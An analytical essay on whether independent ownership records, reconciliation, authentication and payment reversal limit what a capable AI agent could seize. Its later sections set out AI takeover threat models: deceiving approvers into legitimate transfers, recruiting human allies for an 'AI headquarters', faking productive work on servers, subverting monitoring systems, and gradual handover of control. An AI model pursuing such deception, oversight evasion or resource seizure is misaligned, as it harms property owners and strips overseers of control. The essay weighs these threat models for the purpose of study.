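# Do redundant, independent records limit what a capable AI agent could seize?

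## How ownership is recorded and how instructions are checked

Most wealth in a modern economy exists as an entry in a record. A bank balance, a company share or the title to a house belongs to a particular person because a register names that person, and because banks, courts and buyers act on what the register shows. Organisations often keep such records in several places, under separate management, and compare them to catch errors and theft. They developed these checks with human clerks and thieves in mind, and people disagree about how well the checks would work against an AI system that could break into the computers they run on.

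A *capable AI agent* is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and matches or exceeds skilled people at computer work, including breaking into systems. In the "hack everything" scenario, such an agent enters the computers of banks, registries, companies and governments faster than anyone can respond. It gains money and authority by rewriting the records or issuing orders in their owners' names. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, in which an AI hacks software across the world, manipulates people and quickly generates vast wealth for itself or its human allies.

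Banks already face a milder form of the problem. Axios' *AI's threat to your money* (2026) describes a rising risk of both large attacks on financial infrastructure and small, targeted frauds that drain one person's account. An attack on infrastructure may corrupt the records, while a fraud usually leaves them intact and corrupts the instruction the bank receives. Banks have separate safeguards for each.

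### Claims and registers

*Money in the modern economy* (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014) defines a financial asset as a claim on someone else. When a customer has £500 in a current account, the bank owes them £500, but they do not own £500 of anything in a vault. Such claims, called bank deposits, made up 97% of the money that the British public held in December 2013, and notes and coins made up the rest.

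Every claim of this kind is also somebody's debt, so it belongs in both parties' books, and the debtor has a reason to keep its own record. If a false entry adds £1 million to a customer's balance, it also adds £1 million to what the bank owes, so the bank has a strong reason to object.

Land, houses and gold differ, as McLeay and colleagues point out, because nobody owes the owner anything. But a landowner cannot move land or guard all of it, and so in practice relies on a right to keep others out, which courts will enforce. The usual evidence of that right is a public register. HM Land Registry keeps the register for England and Wales, and in most of the United States a county office files the deeds. For shares, the company or a registrar it hires keeps the list of shareholders. The Bank of England's *A brief introduction to the Real-Time Gross Settlement system and CHAPS* names CREST,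 which a private company operates, as the system that settles trades in British shares and government bonds. An investor who buys through a broker often appears only in the broker's books, while the shareholder list names a company that holds the shares for all the broker's clients.

### One bank transfer

Suppose that a house buyer's solicitor in England sends £300,000 to the seller's solicitor, who banks elsewhere. Solicitors commonly use CHAPS for this, a payment system that the Bank of England runs for large and urgent sums. CHAPS carries about 0.5% of British payments by number and 92% by value. In 2024 it settled around 208,000 payments a day, worth £1.7 million on average. The transfer goes roughly as follows:

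1. The buyer's solicitor instructs her bank to pay. The bank checks that the instruction comes from her and that the account holds enough money.
2. The bank lowers her balance in its own ledger by £300,000. It now owes her that much less.
3. The bank sends the payment through CHAPS. Both banks hold accounts at the Bank of England, which moves £300,000 from one to the other in its Real-Time Gross Settlement system (RTGS). "Gross" means that each payment settles individually.
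4. The receiving bank raises the seller's solicitor's balance in its own ledger by £300,000.
5. Both solicitors see the payment on their statements and enter it in their firms' books.

The payment has now left entries in the systems of two commercial banks and a central bank, and in the books of two law firms. Several of these are *independent records*, which are separate accounts of the same fact, kept by different parties or systems so that changing one does not change the others. An online statement barely qualifies, because the bank generates it from the ledger it is supposed to confirm. A copy the customer saved last month is better evidence, and so are the firm's own books, provided nobody fills them in by copying the bank's figures.

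Separate records reveal errors only when someone compares them. *Reconciliation* is the routine comparison of two records to find and explain differences. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Account Management Information Guide* (2026) describes how American banks do this with their central bank. At the end of each accounting day, the Federal Reserve produces a statement for every bank with an account, showing the opening balance, each debit and credit, and the closing balance. The bank checks this against its own books and can contact the Federal Reserve about a discrepancy. It can also check during the day, because balances for large wire transfers update almost at once and a file of most other transactions is available up to twelve times a day. Corrections are routine enough that the statement marks items the Federal Reserve processed in error and reversed the same day.

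Federal Reserve Financial Services also warns that its balance service is no substitute for a bank's own tracking. A bank that adopted the central bank's numbers would have no separate record to check them against.

Small payments leave fewer records. According to the Bank of England, most British electronic payments settle *net*. The payment system's operator adds up what each bank owes and is due over a cycle, then sends the central bank a single figure for each bank. Faster Payments, a system for everyday transfers, settled only about £1.9 billion a day this way in 2024. A month's rent paid through it therefore has no entry of its own at the Bank of England, which can confirm only each bank's net total. The operator and the two commercial banks hold the details of the payment.

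More importantly, reconciliation can't detect fraud when the records agree. If an intruder typed a false £300,000 into the receiving bank's ledger, the comparison would show a gap because no matching sum would have arrived at the Bank of England. But if a fraudster persuaded the buyer's solicitor to send the money to the wrong account, all the records would accurately show the same payment. CHAPS payments also reach *finality*, the point after which nobody can reverse a transfer without the recipient's consent or a court order.

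### The split tally

Giving each party a record is a much older practice than banking. From the twelfth century until 1826, the Exchequer, the English royal treasury, issued receipts on notched sticks. *Exchequer Tallies* (Jenkinson, 1911) describes how a clerk cut notches of fixed widths to show the sum, a thumb's breadth for £100 and a grain of ripe barley for £1, and then split the stick lengthwise through the notches. The payer kept the larger piece, the stock, and the Exchequer kept the other, the foil. Anyone who later cut an extra notch in one piece could not cut it in the other, and the University of London's *Tally sticks* notes that putting the two back together would expose the change.

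People still tried to alter tallies. In 1297 a sheriff gave William de Brochose 60 shillings in cash to deliver to the Exchequer, along with a tally for an earlier payment. He kept the cash and added 60 shillings' worth of notches to the tally. He went to prison for a year and a day, although Jenkinson does not record how officials caught him. Jenkinson thought such fraud hopeless "if the Exchequer did its duty". That condition matters because officials could use the foil to detect fraud only if a clerk fetched it from the storeroom.

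Two records can match and both be fictitious. By the fourteenth century the Exchequer had begun paying its creditors with receipts made out to taxpayers who had not yet paid, leaving the creditors to collect the money. It entered these receipts on its roll as though cash had come in. An entry from 1444 records £7 as received from two customs collectors at Chichester who had handed over nothing. The clerks knew this, and a note in the margin named the lord who was to have the money, but a stranger who compared only the sums would not have noticed that the payment was fictitious.

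### Cash, keys and computing power

Some assets are controlled mainly through possession or access rather than through a register. A banknote is a claim on the central bank, but it does not identify its holder. A thief can spend it without having any legal right to it, and there is no ledger that could be corrected to undo the theft.

Cryptocurrency comes close to cash in this respect, even though it relies on an elaborate record. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, explain that a person needs only a pair of cryptographic keys to hold it. The public key yields an address, and the private key, a secret number, authorises payments from that address. A bank must identify its customers, and it can halt a payment, freeze an account and often reverse an error. Marino and Juels argue that a blockchain, the shared ledger on which a cryptocurrency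 runs, has no such point of control. Authorities can step in mainly where people exchange coins for ordinary money or leave their keys with a company. Some dollar-linked tokens are an exception, because their issuers can freeze them. AI systems already hold cryptocurrency. People gave one AI agent a wallet containing a joke currency called $GOAT, without needing a bank to accept the agent as a customer. The agent promoted the currency online, and its holding rose above $1 million.

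Every computer in a blockchain's network receives a full copy of the ledger. This extreme redundancy defeats a forger who alters one copy, but it doesn't protect an owner whose private key someone else has used, because the network treats the transfer as valid and every copy records it. Even a thousand copies made under one rule are a much weaker safeguard than two records kept by parties who would each notice a loss.

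Contracts and property records name the company that owns a data centre, but its processors will run programs for anyone with working credentials. An intruder can therefore use the computing power without changing the ownership records. The owner can still revoke the credentials or cut the power, so the intruder's access lasts only until the owner notices and acts.

### Checks on the instruction

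Matching records cannot show that the right person gave an order, so institutions check the order too. *Authentication* establishes who is giving it. NIST, the American standards agency, recognises three kinds of evidence: something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a phone or a security key; and something you are, such as a fingerprint. Multi-factor authentication requires at least two of these kinds. NIST's *Digital Identity Model* counts a password plus a PIN as one factor, because a person knows both and a thief might learn them in the same way. It accepts a fingerprint or a face only together with a physical device.

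Authorisation is separate from authentication and determines what a person may do. For instance, before a bank opens an account with the Federal Reserve, its board must adopt a list of the individuals who may transact business for the bank. An intruder who passes as a junior employee has defeated authentication but may still lack the authority to move money.

An *out-of-band check* confirms an instruction through a different channel from the one that carried it. For example, if an email asks a company to pay a supplier at a new account, an employee calls the supplier on a number already on file, because a fraudster could have supplied any number in the email. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* covers the related case of logging in, where a service contacts the user's device over a second channel. It doesn't allow email as that channel, and it gives the user ten minutes to complete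 the login. It also no longer allows users to approve a request with just a tap, because attackers had sent repeated requests until tired users approved one. NIST still does not class the method as resistant to phishing, the use of fake messages or websites to obtain secrets, because a user can pass a code to an impostor. Phishing is one form of *social engineering*, which means getting past a safeguard by deceiving or persuading the people who operate it.

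*Dual control* is a rule that no person or account can complete an action alone. For example, one employee enters a large payment and another releases it. The rule stops a dishonest clerk or an intruder with one stolen login. It does much less against an intruder who controls both accounts, unless the second employee must also do something away from the computer.

An offline backup is a copy of the records on a disk or tape that staff disconnect from the network. An intruder in the live system cannot reach it, so the organisation can use it to restore lost data or to see what an entry looked like before someone changed it. However, the backup lacks any entries made since it was last updated, and it includes any changes the intruder made before then.

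Security engineers call the combination of several such safeguards *defence in depth*. An attacker who defeats one layer still faces the others. Extra layers add less protection the more weaknesses they share, because a shared weakness can make several layers fail together. This is called a *common-cause failure*, and it happens, for example, when a password and the code meant to back it up are both on the same compromised phone.

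### Seizure, use and disruption

"Taking over" an asset can mean several things, and the records affect each one differently. *Seizure* means gaining lasting control that others accept or cannot undo. *Use without ownership* means getting an asset to serve one's ends while the records still name someone else as owner. *Disruption* means destroying an asset or record, or blocking access to it, without gaining the asset.

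An agent would have seized a data centre if a court upheld the agent's title to it, or if nobody could remove whoever held the site on the agent's behalf. If the agent ran its own programs there under an employee's login, it would be using the data centre without owning it. If it wiped the machines, it would be disrupting the data centre.

Independent records protect better against seizure than against unauthorised use or disruption. A forger who wants to keep a building needs the forged deed to withstand every comparison with the seller's papers, the lender's file and the memories of the people who work there. Independent title records don't prevent unauthorised use, because they remain accurate while someone else uses the property. The owner has to notice odd activity and be able to shut it off. Spare copies help with recovery from disruption, but they don't prevent it, because the attacker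 doesn't need anyone to believe a false record. A bank that needs two weeks to restore its ledger is still closed during that time.

Evidence about one outcome is therefore weak evidence about the others. Criminals who paralysed a company could not necessarily have come to own it, and a forger whose deed was later reversed by a court may have been able to use the building in the meantime. Disruption can also lead to seizure of something else. Locking a company's files gives criminals none of its property, but if the company pays the ransom in cryptocurrency, they may keep the money.

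## The case that separate records prevent large-scale seizure

The case against the "hack everything" scenario can accept that an agent could break into a bank's computers. Axios reported that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began a tightly controlled release of Mythos, a model that Anthropic said could cripple parts of the internet, including major financial institutions. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called a meeting with the biggest names on Wall Street to discuss it. But an agent that breaks in and changes the balances in a bank's computers gains money only if other people accept the new balances.

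This argument seems to have no standard statement. Writers on payments, computer security and AI risk each defend a part of it, and some of them reject the conclusion. Assembled from those parts, it has five premises:

1. People own most assets only because others recognise them as the owners. This is a fact about bank deposits, shares and land. It is much less true of cash and cryptocurrency.
2. Banks, courts and buyers can draw on many records when they decide whom to recognise. This is a fact about large payments and about land, but small payments leave fewer records.
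3. The records differ in their software, in who keeps them, and in whether they are on paper or on a computer. This is true of some assets today. Records that look separate may still share a weakness.
4. Changing all the records consistently, without anyone noticing, is far harder than changing one. Applied to a capable AI agent, this is a forecast.
5. People reverse a forgery once they detect it. Banks do this routinely with ordinary errors, but it is a forecast that they could do it after an attack on thousands of accounts.

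If all five hold, breaking into computers does not by itself transfer wealth or authority. This conclusion is narrow, because an agent might still deceive the people who keep the records, use assets it doesn't own, or shut a bank down. It also depends on whether the records really are separate, whether anyone would notice a forgery, and whether they could undo it in time. Past frauds, studies of layered defences and experiments on AI deception provide evidence on those points.

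### Records in different hands

My Money Blog, a personal finance site, retells a New York Times report about a Fidelity Investments customer who regained control of her accounts because she had her own record of an account number. The customer, a Ms. Gruntmane, logged in and found that her accounts had disappeared and her balance was zero. Fidelity's telephone staff told her she had no accounts there and asked whether she meant to call a rival firm. They also refused to connect her with the fraud department, reasoning that there could be no fraud without any trace of an account. Fidelity blamed an uncommon glitch, which arose because she had opened some accounts with one type of taxpayer number and some with another.

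No attacker caused this, but it shows how an outside record can help correct an error. Fidelity evidently still had the accounts, and its staff found them using a detail that did not come from the faulty screen. The case also shows how readily staff can believe one wrong screen. Patrick McKenzie, who writes about payments and banking, observes in *Seeing like a Bank* that banks often seem disorganised to their customers, which is alarming in institutions that are supposed to keep track of all the money.

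As a precaution, the blogger receives paper statements for his important accounts, saves digital ones to an external drive, and splits his assets between firms. Some of his readers doubted that paper had made the difference. Gruntmane apparently reached the fraud department on a second call, without showing anyone a document. One reader noted that many statements now show only the last few digits of the account number. Another thought a suspicious firm might dismiss a paper statement as a forgery. These are good objections. The account number worked because Fidelity could look it up in its own systems. If an intruder had corrupted those systems too, someone would have had to weigh the statement as evidence, and the account holder might have waited a long time for her money.

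In an interview that CBS (2025) aired on 26 April 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern neural networks, said that he no longer considered Canadian banks safe and had spread his money among three of them. TechRadar's *The Godfather of AI is more worried than ever* reports the same precaution. According to the transcript on My Money Blog, he imagined a cyberattack in which the attacker sold the shares a bank held for him, after which his money would be gone. He expected that if one bank went down, the others would take security much more seriously.

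Hinton's precaution of spreading money between banks is weak support for the argument, because he assumes the bank would not reverse the false sale. Spreading money limits the loss from any one bank, but it doesn't create a second record of any deposit, since each bank records only its own part. It also relies on the banks not sharing a flaw. Laura Spiekerman, cofounder of the fraud-prevention firm Alloy, made a related point to Axios about keeping everyday money and savings in separate places. She said the benefit comes partly from each place having different authentication and protections.

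Split accounts give little protection against a caller who persuades the saver to empty them. Money Talks News' *Can AI Crack Your Bank's Encryption?* (2026) describes AI phone scammers as a bigger worry than broken encryption. Using three banks would also help little if the whole financial system failed, though that would be disruption rather than seizure. Landymore's *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping* (2026) reports that some AI experts are preparing for such a failure.

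### Paper and disconnected computers

The third premise is strongest for paper files and for *air-gapped* computers, which are not connected to any network. José Luis Ricón discusses air gaps in *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), an essay on his blog Nintil about whether an advanced AI could overpower humanity.

Ricón argues that people understand fairly well how air gaps can be crossed. Someone may carry in an infected USB drive, as happened with Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Researchers have also shown that an isolated computer can leak data by radio. But he distinguishes leaking data from taking control, and he knew of no case of anyone taking over an isolated machine from outside without physical access or human help. He offered $1,000 to anyone who could convince him that an isolated computer could take over surrounding machines that nobody had engineered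 to allow it. He expected that air gaps would continue to fail mainly through social engineering.

So an air gap still requires trusting people, but it forces an intruder to get past a person or a locked door as well as a password. That supports the third premise, provided the staff who guard the isolated copy don't simply follow instructions sent over the compromised network.

In *The Galactica option*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) proposes taking many systems offline, including electricity substations, cars and home refrigerators, because he thinks most things never needed to be online. The title refers to the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which a cyberattack disables almost every human ship except those without networked technology. Sloan says that an air gap improves a system's basic security about a thousandfold, but he cites no measurement and concedes that it isn't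 foolproof. His post is about exposure to attack in general and doesn't mention ownership records.

Disconnection is also expensive and inconvenient. Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, points out that energy, water, transport, healthcare and finance are among the sectors most exposed to cyber-enabled sabotage, and also have the strongest short-term incentives to stay connected. A payment system like CHAPS would be too slow if a clerk had to transfer each payment by hand between disconnected computers. Air gaps suit backups and slow-changing records, such as old land deeds, much better than they suit a bank's working ledger.

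### Changing many records at once

The more records an agent forges, the more likely it is to be caught. Suppose an agent falsifies 500 accounts and each forgery has a 1% chance of exposure before the agent can use the money. If those chances are independent, the probability that all 500 escape notice is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%. One discovery would also give banks a reason to examine the rest. An agent trying to seize much of a country's housing would need thousands of forgeries to go undetected, even though a thief who wants one house may well succeed.

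The calculation has two weak points. If one flaw hides every forgery, the chances of detection are not independent, and 500 forgeries may be no more likely to be noticed than one. And if the agent needs the money only for an hour, discovering the first forgery the next morning may be too late.

Ricón argues more broadly that an AI's chances of winning depend on the world around it. He thinks a powerful AI would face severe limits in seventeenth-century London but become dangerous in a connected society, where almost anonymous customers can rent computing power and people deal with each other through screens. He therefore recommends investing in *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand a hostile AI, as well as *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

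Ricón's main example is large data centres. In 2022 a leading language model, GPT-3, needed about 350 gigabytes of memory just to load, far more than a home computer has. He inferred that an advanced AI could run well only in large data centres, so securing a few cloud companies would protect most of the computing power that mattered. His reviewers were less confident. The AI researcher Carl Shulman thought spreading the work over many machines was more feasible than Ricón did, and added that an intruder might take a large amount of a data centre's capacity without its owners noticing. Another reviewer, Niccolò Zanichelli, doubted that the cloud companies were secure enough. Ricón agreed that data centres were the main target and wanted their owners to defend them for that reason. Title deeds would not stop an intruder from using a data centre's computers.

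Ricón also suggested that resilience might be easier to achieve than alignment. Ivan Vendrov, another reviewer, compared this to making self-driving cars safe by building taller highway barriers. Ricón conceded that fixing one system is normally easier than adapting the world to it. But he saw another reason to adapt the world, which was that if a badly aligned AI could easily take over, an obedient one could too if its creator told it to.

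He thinks barriers matter, but he does not think existing ones have made society resilient enough to be safe. In his essay, he sets aside advanced nanotechnology, superhuman persuasion and runaway self-improvement, and still concludes that an AI with great speed, memory and planning ability would be dangerous. He finds it very plausible that such an AI could gain resources by taking over computer systems or holding them to ransom.

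### Defenders with AI of their own

The fourth premise looks weakest if only the attacker has advanced AI. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes that assumption in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and, in one ending, kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories, the second strongest should be able to improve the defences of ordinary buildings.

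He expects computer security to favour defenders in the long run. At first, an attacker with sole access to a superb bug-finding AI will find many flaws. Once such tools are openly available, developers can use them to find and remove flaws before releasing software. He makes exceptions for unimportant software and for flaws that arise because people's intentions are hard to specify. Part of his evidence is a chart of falling bug rates from an AI-generated survey, which is weak support for such a broad forecast.

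Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* gives a clearer basis for the forecast. A defender who finds a flaw can patch it and permanently deny it to attackers, while an attacker who finds one can use it only until someone fixes it. According to the article, AI systems were not very good at patching at the time. Even a perfect patch protects only the machines that run it, and 1News' *Why banks are so worried the latest AI models will rob them* (2026) notes that banks use many systems that are decades old.

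Buterin also argues that defenders can deter an attack without being able to stop it completely. An AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that had a high probability of even partial failure. He makes this point about biological weapons, but it also applies to forged records, because an agent with something to lose might not forge anything if one exposed entry could lead people to shut it down.

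His conditions are demanding, though. Local authorities must control their own security, the leading AI must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once, and people must still want to defend themselves. He believes defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, and he calls his arguments speculative. He doesn't claim that today's institutions are ready. He mentions that large parts of government still run on pen and paper as an example of human slowness, and he sees no valid security reason for it. If officials elsewhere agree with him, they will replace their paper records, and the third premise will become less true.

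Kokotajlo, replying in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), accepted that a friendly AI and a rival company could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack. But he predicted that power would already be too concentrated, and that a friendly AI six months behind the leader would probably lose. Another commenter, abramdemski, noted that the best AIs in the scenario all belong to one coalition, so they could quietly fail to build whatever would stop them. Tom Davidson was more hopeful because a takeover would still require years of physical construction, which made a six-month lag seem small.

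The argument from records assumes less than Buterin's. A county clerk with a paper deed can contradict a forged database without being as intelligent as the forger. But she needs a reason to check the deed, and a way to decide which record to trust when the two disagree.

### Undoing a false transfer

Detection protects owners only if somebody then corrects the record. In *Finality does not exist in payments*, McKenzie argues that people overestimate how permanent payments are. He treats finality as a probability that depends on the payment system, the facts of the transaction, the parties' relationship and the law. Wire transfers are more final than credit card payments, but banks reverse them too.

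Banks often reverse a mistaken wire through an agreement known as a *hold harmless*. Someone at the sending bank calls a counterpart at the receiving bank and explains the mistake. The two agree to undo the payment and record the agreement in a short document, in which the sending bank promises to cover the receiving bank's losses if the authorities later decide the reversal was improper. The conversation may take only minutes. It works because the banks trust each other and because wires, unlike most payments, are valuable enough to justify a person's attention.

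The state backs up these private arrangements. McKenzie gives the example of a 2016 bitcoin transfer, then worth $70 million, which the US government partly reversed in 2022. Bitcoin had no procedure for reversing it, and the work took several federal agencies more than five years. McKenzie estimates that the sum had grown to about $4.5 billion by then, and guesses that banks reverse that much through hold harmlesses every few days.

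This is good evidence that a computer's decision about ownership need not be final. It is weaker evidence about a mass attack, and McKenzie does not discuss AI. He notes that reversals are harder across borders, where banks may not trust each other, and that authorities formally decide only hundreds of thousands of disputes among billions of payments a year. An attack that produced millions of disputes would exceed the system's normal load, and people still disagree about whether banks could recover stolen deposits at that scale.

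Compensation can make a seizure look reversed when only the victim's loss has been repaired. 1News tells savers not to worry too much, partly because Australia insures the first A$250,000 of a customer's deposits. That insurance may repay the saver, but it does not recover the money from the thief.

Banks can improve their chances of stopping fraud by delaying suspicious payments. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is on the Rise*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, recommends using AI to spot uncertain cases early and delay them so that people have time to judge them. It argues that such delays could prevent more losses than perfect real-time prediction alone.

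### Orders that people may not follow

Authority depends on recognition even more directly than property does. A forged order from a minister or a chief executive has no effect until someone carries it out. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus argues that stories of AI takeover badly underestimate how hard it is to get people to do things. He borrows the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term *friction* for the faulty information, breakdowns and resistance that spoil plans.

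Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it with a small circle and depended on informants, spies and officers who told their superiors what they wanted to hear. Elkus suggests that an AI without a body would also depend on people, who might misunderstand it, cheat it or pursue their own interests. Uber and Lyft drivers have already colluded to raise prices by tricking the software that managed them. In Elkus's satirical alternative to the usual takeover story, ageing residents who oppose all local development stop the AI from acquiring property.

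Elkus admits that none of this decisively refutes the takeover scenarios. An agent might need only a few cooperative people, and it could try again after a failure if nobody had identified it. Friction also hinders defenders. In one of his examples, American health authorities failed to persuade the public to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. After a mass falsification of records, banks and governments would have to ask millions of people to distrust their screens, find their old statements and wait, and many might refuse.

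## The case that such records offer little protection

Elkus expects people to obstruct an AI's plans, but people also approve the entries in every register. Instead of forging entries, a capable agent could deceive, bribe or threaten the people authorized to approve a transfer. They would then make the entries themselves, and all the records would agree. This can be called the *corrupted approval* objection.

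The *willing handover* objection holds that people will put AI systems in charge of their property because it is profitable, and that an agent can also earn money and act through human allies. None of this requires improper approval. Both objections are compatible with banks noticing a forged balance and reversing it.

### Approvals that make every record agree

Suppose an AI system that handles purchasing for a manufacturer tells the finance director that the firm needs £2 million of servers for a design project. The project is a pretext. The director approves the order, a colleague releases the payment, and the supplier delivers the machines. As with the solicitor who pays the wrong account, all the records match, because the sale took place. Dual control doesn't help if both employees rely on the same false report.

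The argument from records relies on the difficulty of changing many records consistently, but here one approval changes them all through the ordinary procedures. It also relies on people reversing a forgery once they detect it, and in this case nobody has forged an entry.

Owners still have some remedies, but these depend on someone who knows the truth coming forward. A deceived director will object once they learn of the deception, and a court can often set aside a transfer obtained by fraud. A bribed director has a reason to stay silent, and a threatened one may be afraid to speak.

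In one essay, Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, supposes that people keep building AI systems with human-like research and planning abilities, and that these systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. He considers whether they could succeed, and does not argue that they would want to try. He expects the AIs to recruit people with manipulation, deception and threats, but also with sincere promises. They might tell people that AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better.

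In Karnofsky's account, the AIs' main difficulty is that people could shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs would want property where nobody could switch them off, which he calls an "AI headquarters". Human allies could rent the servers and acquire the site. Karnofsky points out that the headquarters would then officially be human property, so the authorities might find the danger very hard to detect. The land register would correctly name the ally who bought the land, and no second record would contradict it.

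But the register would also protect the ally against the agent. If the two fell out, the ally could sell the site or call the police, and the agent would have no title to assert. The agent would be using the site without owning it, and this would become seizure only if the ally could no longer back out. Karnofsky thinks this could happen. A headquarters might gather enough weapons and allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many fairly small countries today.

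The arithmetic that made 500 forgeries risky also applies to accomplices. If each has an independent 2% chance of exposing the scheme, the probability that none of them does is about 2% with 200 accomplices and about 90% with five. Karnofsky believes that a relatively modest amount of property could house a huge population of AIs, so a handful of people might be enough to begin. Gaining lasting control of a country's housing or courts would involve far more people, and in that case the argument from records regains much of its strength.

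### False appearances

Karnofsky's other route to a safe base relies on deceiving a company's staff. AIs already running on the company's servers might exploit security flaws to keep up what he calls "fakery", in which they appear to be working hard on profitable projects while using the servers for their own purposes.

*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, extends the idea to whole countries. It begins with an AI company that takes advice from a system it does not understand. The system secretly gains control of rival companies' AIs, and competition then drives the major powers to automate their economies and armies with its help. Eventually people cannot follow events without AI assistance, and the AI has subverted the experts' monitoring systems. The post compares the false information on the experts' screens to the false readings Stuxnet gave technicians at Natanz,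 the Iranian site it attacked.

On this argument, the records are not really separate. If one intruder controls what a dozen instruments display, an engineer who checks all of them is in effect consulting a single record. The Stuxnet comparison shows that false readings can mislead trained operators, but it is much weaker evidence for the post's scenario. There, the deception has to fool experts in rival states, who have strong reasons to distrust each other's systems, until their economies are automated.

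One reader of the post described it as *exploratory engineering* rather than a forecast, meaning a self-contained sketch that often rests on assumptions almost nobody expects to hold. Another objected that the story fails if people keep control of dangerous equipment such as robot factories, drones and virus laboratories, or if other AIs oppose the hostile one. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* deals with the rival AIs by supposing that the hostile one hacks them, bribes them or finds that they already share its goals. That is possible, but it would have to be true of all the leading systems for the scenario to work.

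An agent that wanted computing power would also face fewer independent records than one that wanted cash. If AIs reported false profits, the company would soon find less money in its bank account than its own screens showed, because the bank keeps a separate ledger. The AIs would have to earn real profits or corrupt the bank's figures as well. But nobody outside the company normally keeps a separate record of what its servers compute. The electricity supplier records how much power they draw, but that figure can be the same whether the servers are designing a product or working for the AIs.

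### Why people might stop checking

The willing handover objection is consistent with every premise of the argument from records. Even if deeds are accurate and forgeries always fail, owners can still let AI systems decide what happens to their property. Duncan Sabien defends this view in *Takeover Not Required* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI tries to persuade governments and companies to stop AI development before systems become too powerful to control. The essay is part of a series of individual authors' opinions, which MIRI as a whole may not share.

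Sabien argues that powerful AIs will not need to seize important systems, because people will "hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically". He reasons from the way people choose software:

1. An AI able to threaten humanity would almost by definition be the most powerful system available.
2. The most powerful system is the one that performs best on the widest range of tasks.
3. People quickly connect the best-performing system to anything that can make money, save lives or speed up research.
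4. So the AI able to threaten humanity will probably already be running much of the economy and its infrastructure.

He supports the third step with the industry's record. Companies let their models write and run code, often with only token supervision, and customers rushed to connect them to other tools, even though early safety researchers had argued about how strictly companies would isolate advanced systems. People gave AI this access because it worked. In 2016, for instance, Google used AI from its subsidiary DeepMind to cut the energy it needed to cool its servers by 40%.

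To explain why competition discourages checking, Sabien imagines two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has a team check every recommendation before acting on it. The other follows its AI without checking and can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. If the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm earns far more.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each trade in the example earns £100 on average, and the careful firm makes 20 trades a day while the other makes 2,000. The careful firm earns £2,000 a day and its rival earns £200,000, a gap of about £50 million over a year of 250 trading days. One unchecked mistake that cost more than £50 million would wipe out the advantage. So the firm that stops checking keeps its competitive advantage only while serious errors are rare or someone else bears the losses. A regulator could also remove the advantage by requiring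 both firms to make the same checks, although firms abroad might escape the rule.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the same pressure across an economy. Managers who refuse to rely on AI fall behind those who accept it. As AI speeds up business, people need more AI to keep pace, and they gradually lose the skills they would need to take back control. The paper predicts that governments will face the same choice about their armed forces, because a military without AI would be outmatched. Control passes to AI through many small decisions that each look sensible at the time, without any outright seizure.

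According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. More experienced users gave it more freedom. This partly supports Sabien's prediction that people check less as they come to trust a system, though users who remain for hundreds of sessions may have been more trusting from the start. The study also found few agents at work outside software development. Programmers can usually undo a bad change to code, so the figures are weak evidence of how readily a bank would let an agent release payments without human approval.

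This kind of loss doesn't require a hostile agent. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, another LessWrong post, argues that people will voluntarily give AIs more and more power even if developers make each one serve its user. It predicts that AIs would eventually control an ever-increasing share of the world's real resources. Ownership records would not slow this process, because the owners themselves choose to delegate.

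### Taking control back

An owner who has handed over control can normally revoke it, so anyone raising this objection must also explain why people would leave an AI in charge once they became worried. Sabien argues that switching off one server is easy, but switching off a system everyone depends on requires agreement among people who do not trust each other.

He gives the example of Thomas Edison's death in 1931, when the US government briefly considered cutting off electric power across the country for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars in lost productivity and endanger lives. President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute if they wished.

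Sabien concedes that people will accept more disruption to avert a danger than to honour an inventor. But he thinks they must first agree that the danger is real, and he expects experts to disagree about whether any given AI is dangerous. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, governments closed schools and businesses within weeks, which was far more disruptive than a two-minute blackout. This suggests his example understates what frightened governments can do. The governments that acted quickly believed the threat was real, so their response also fits his condition.

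Each improvement an AI system brings makes people more dependent on it and makes the system harder to give up. Sabien imagines a hospital that saves 100 patients a week without AI and 200 with it. Saving 100 was acceptable before the hospital adopted the AI, but anyone who later proposes removing it is proposing to let 100 people die each week whom the hospital could have saved. Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, relies on similar pressures at an earlier stage. He argues that incentives and coordination problems will lead people to build an AI capable of disempowering humanity if they can.

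The difficulty is much smaller for a single asset. A bank can suspend an agent's access to an account, or a company can cancel its credentials, without needing anyone else to act. Ownership records help by showing who has the right to give that order. Sabien's objection is strongest when the same AI, or several that people cannot tell apart in a crisis, runs so many services that cancelling its access would cause unacceptable disruption. The records would still identify the owners, but the owners would be unwilling to use their rights.

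### Money earned and stolen

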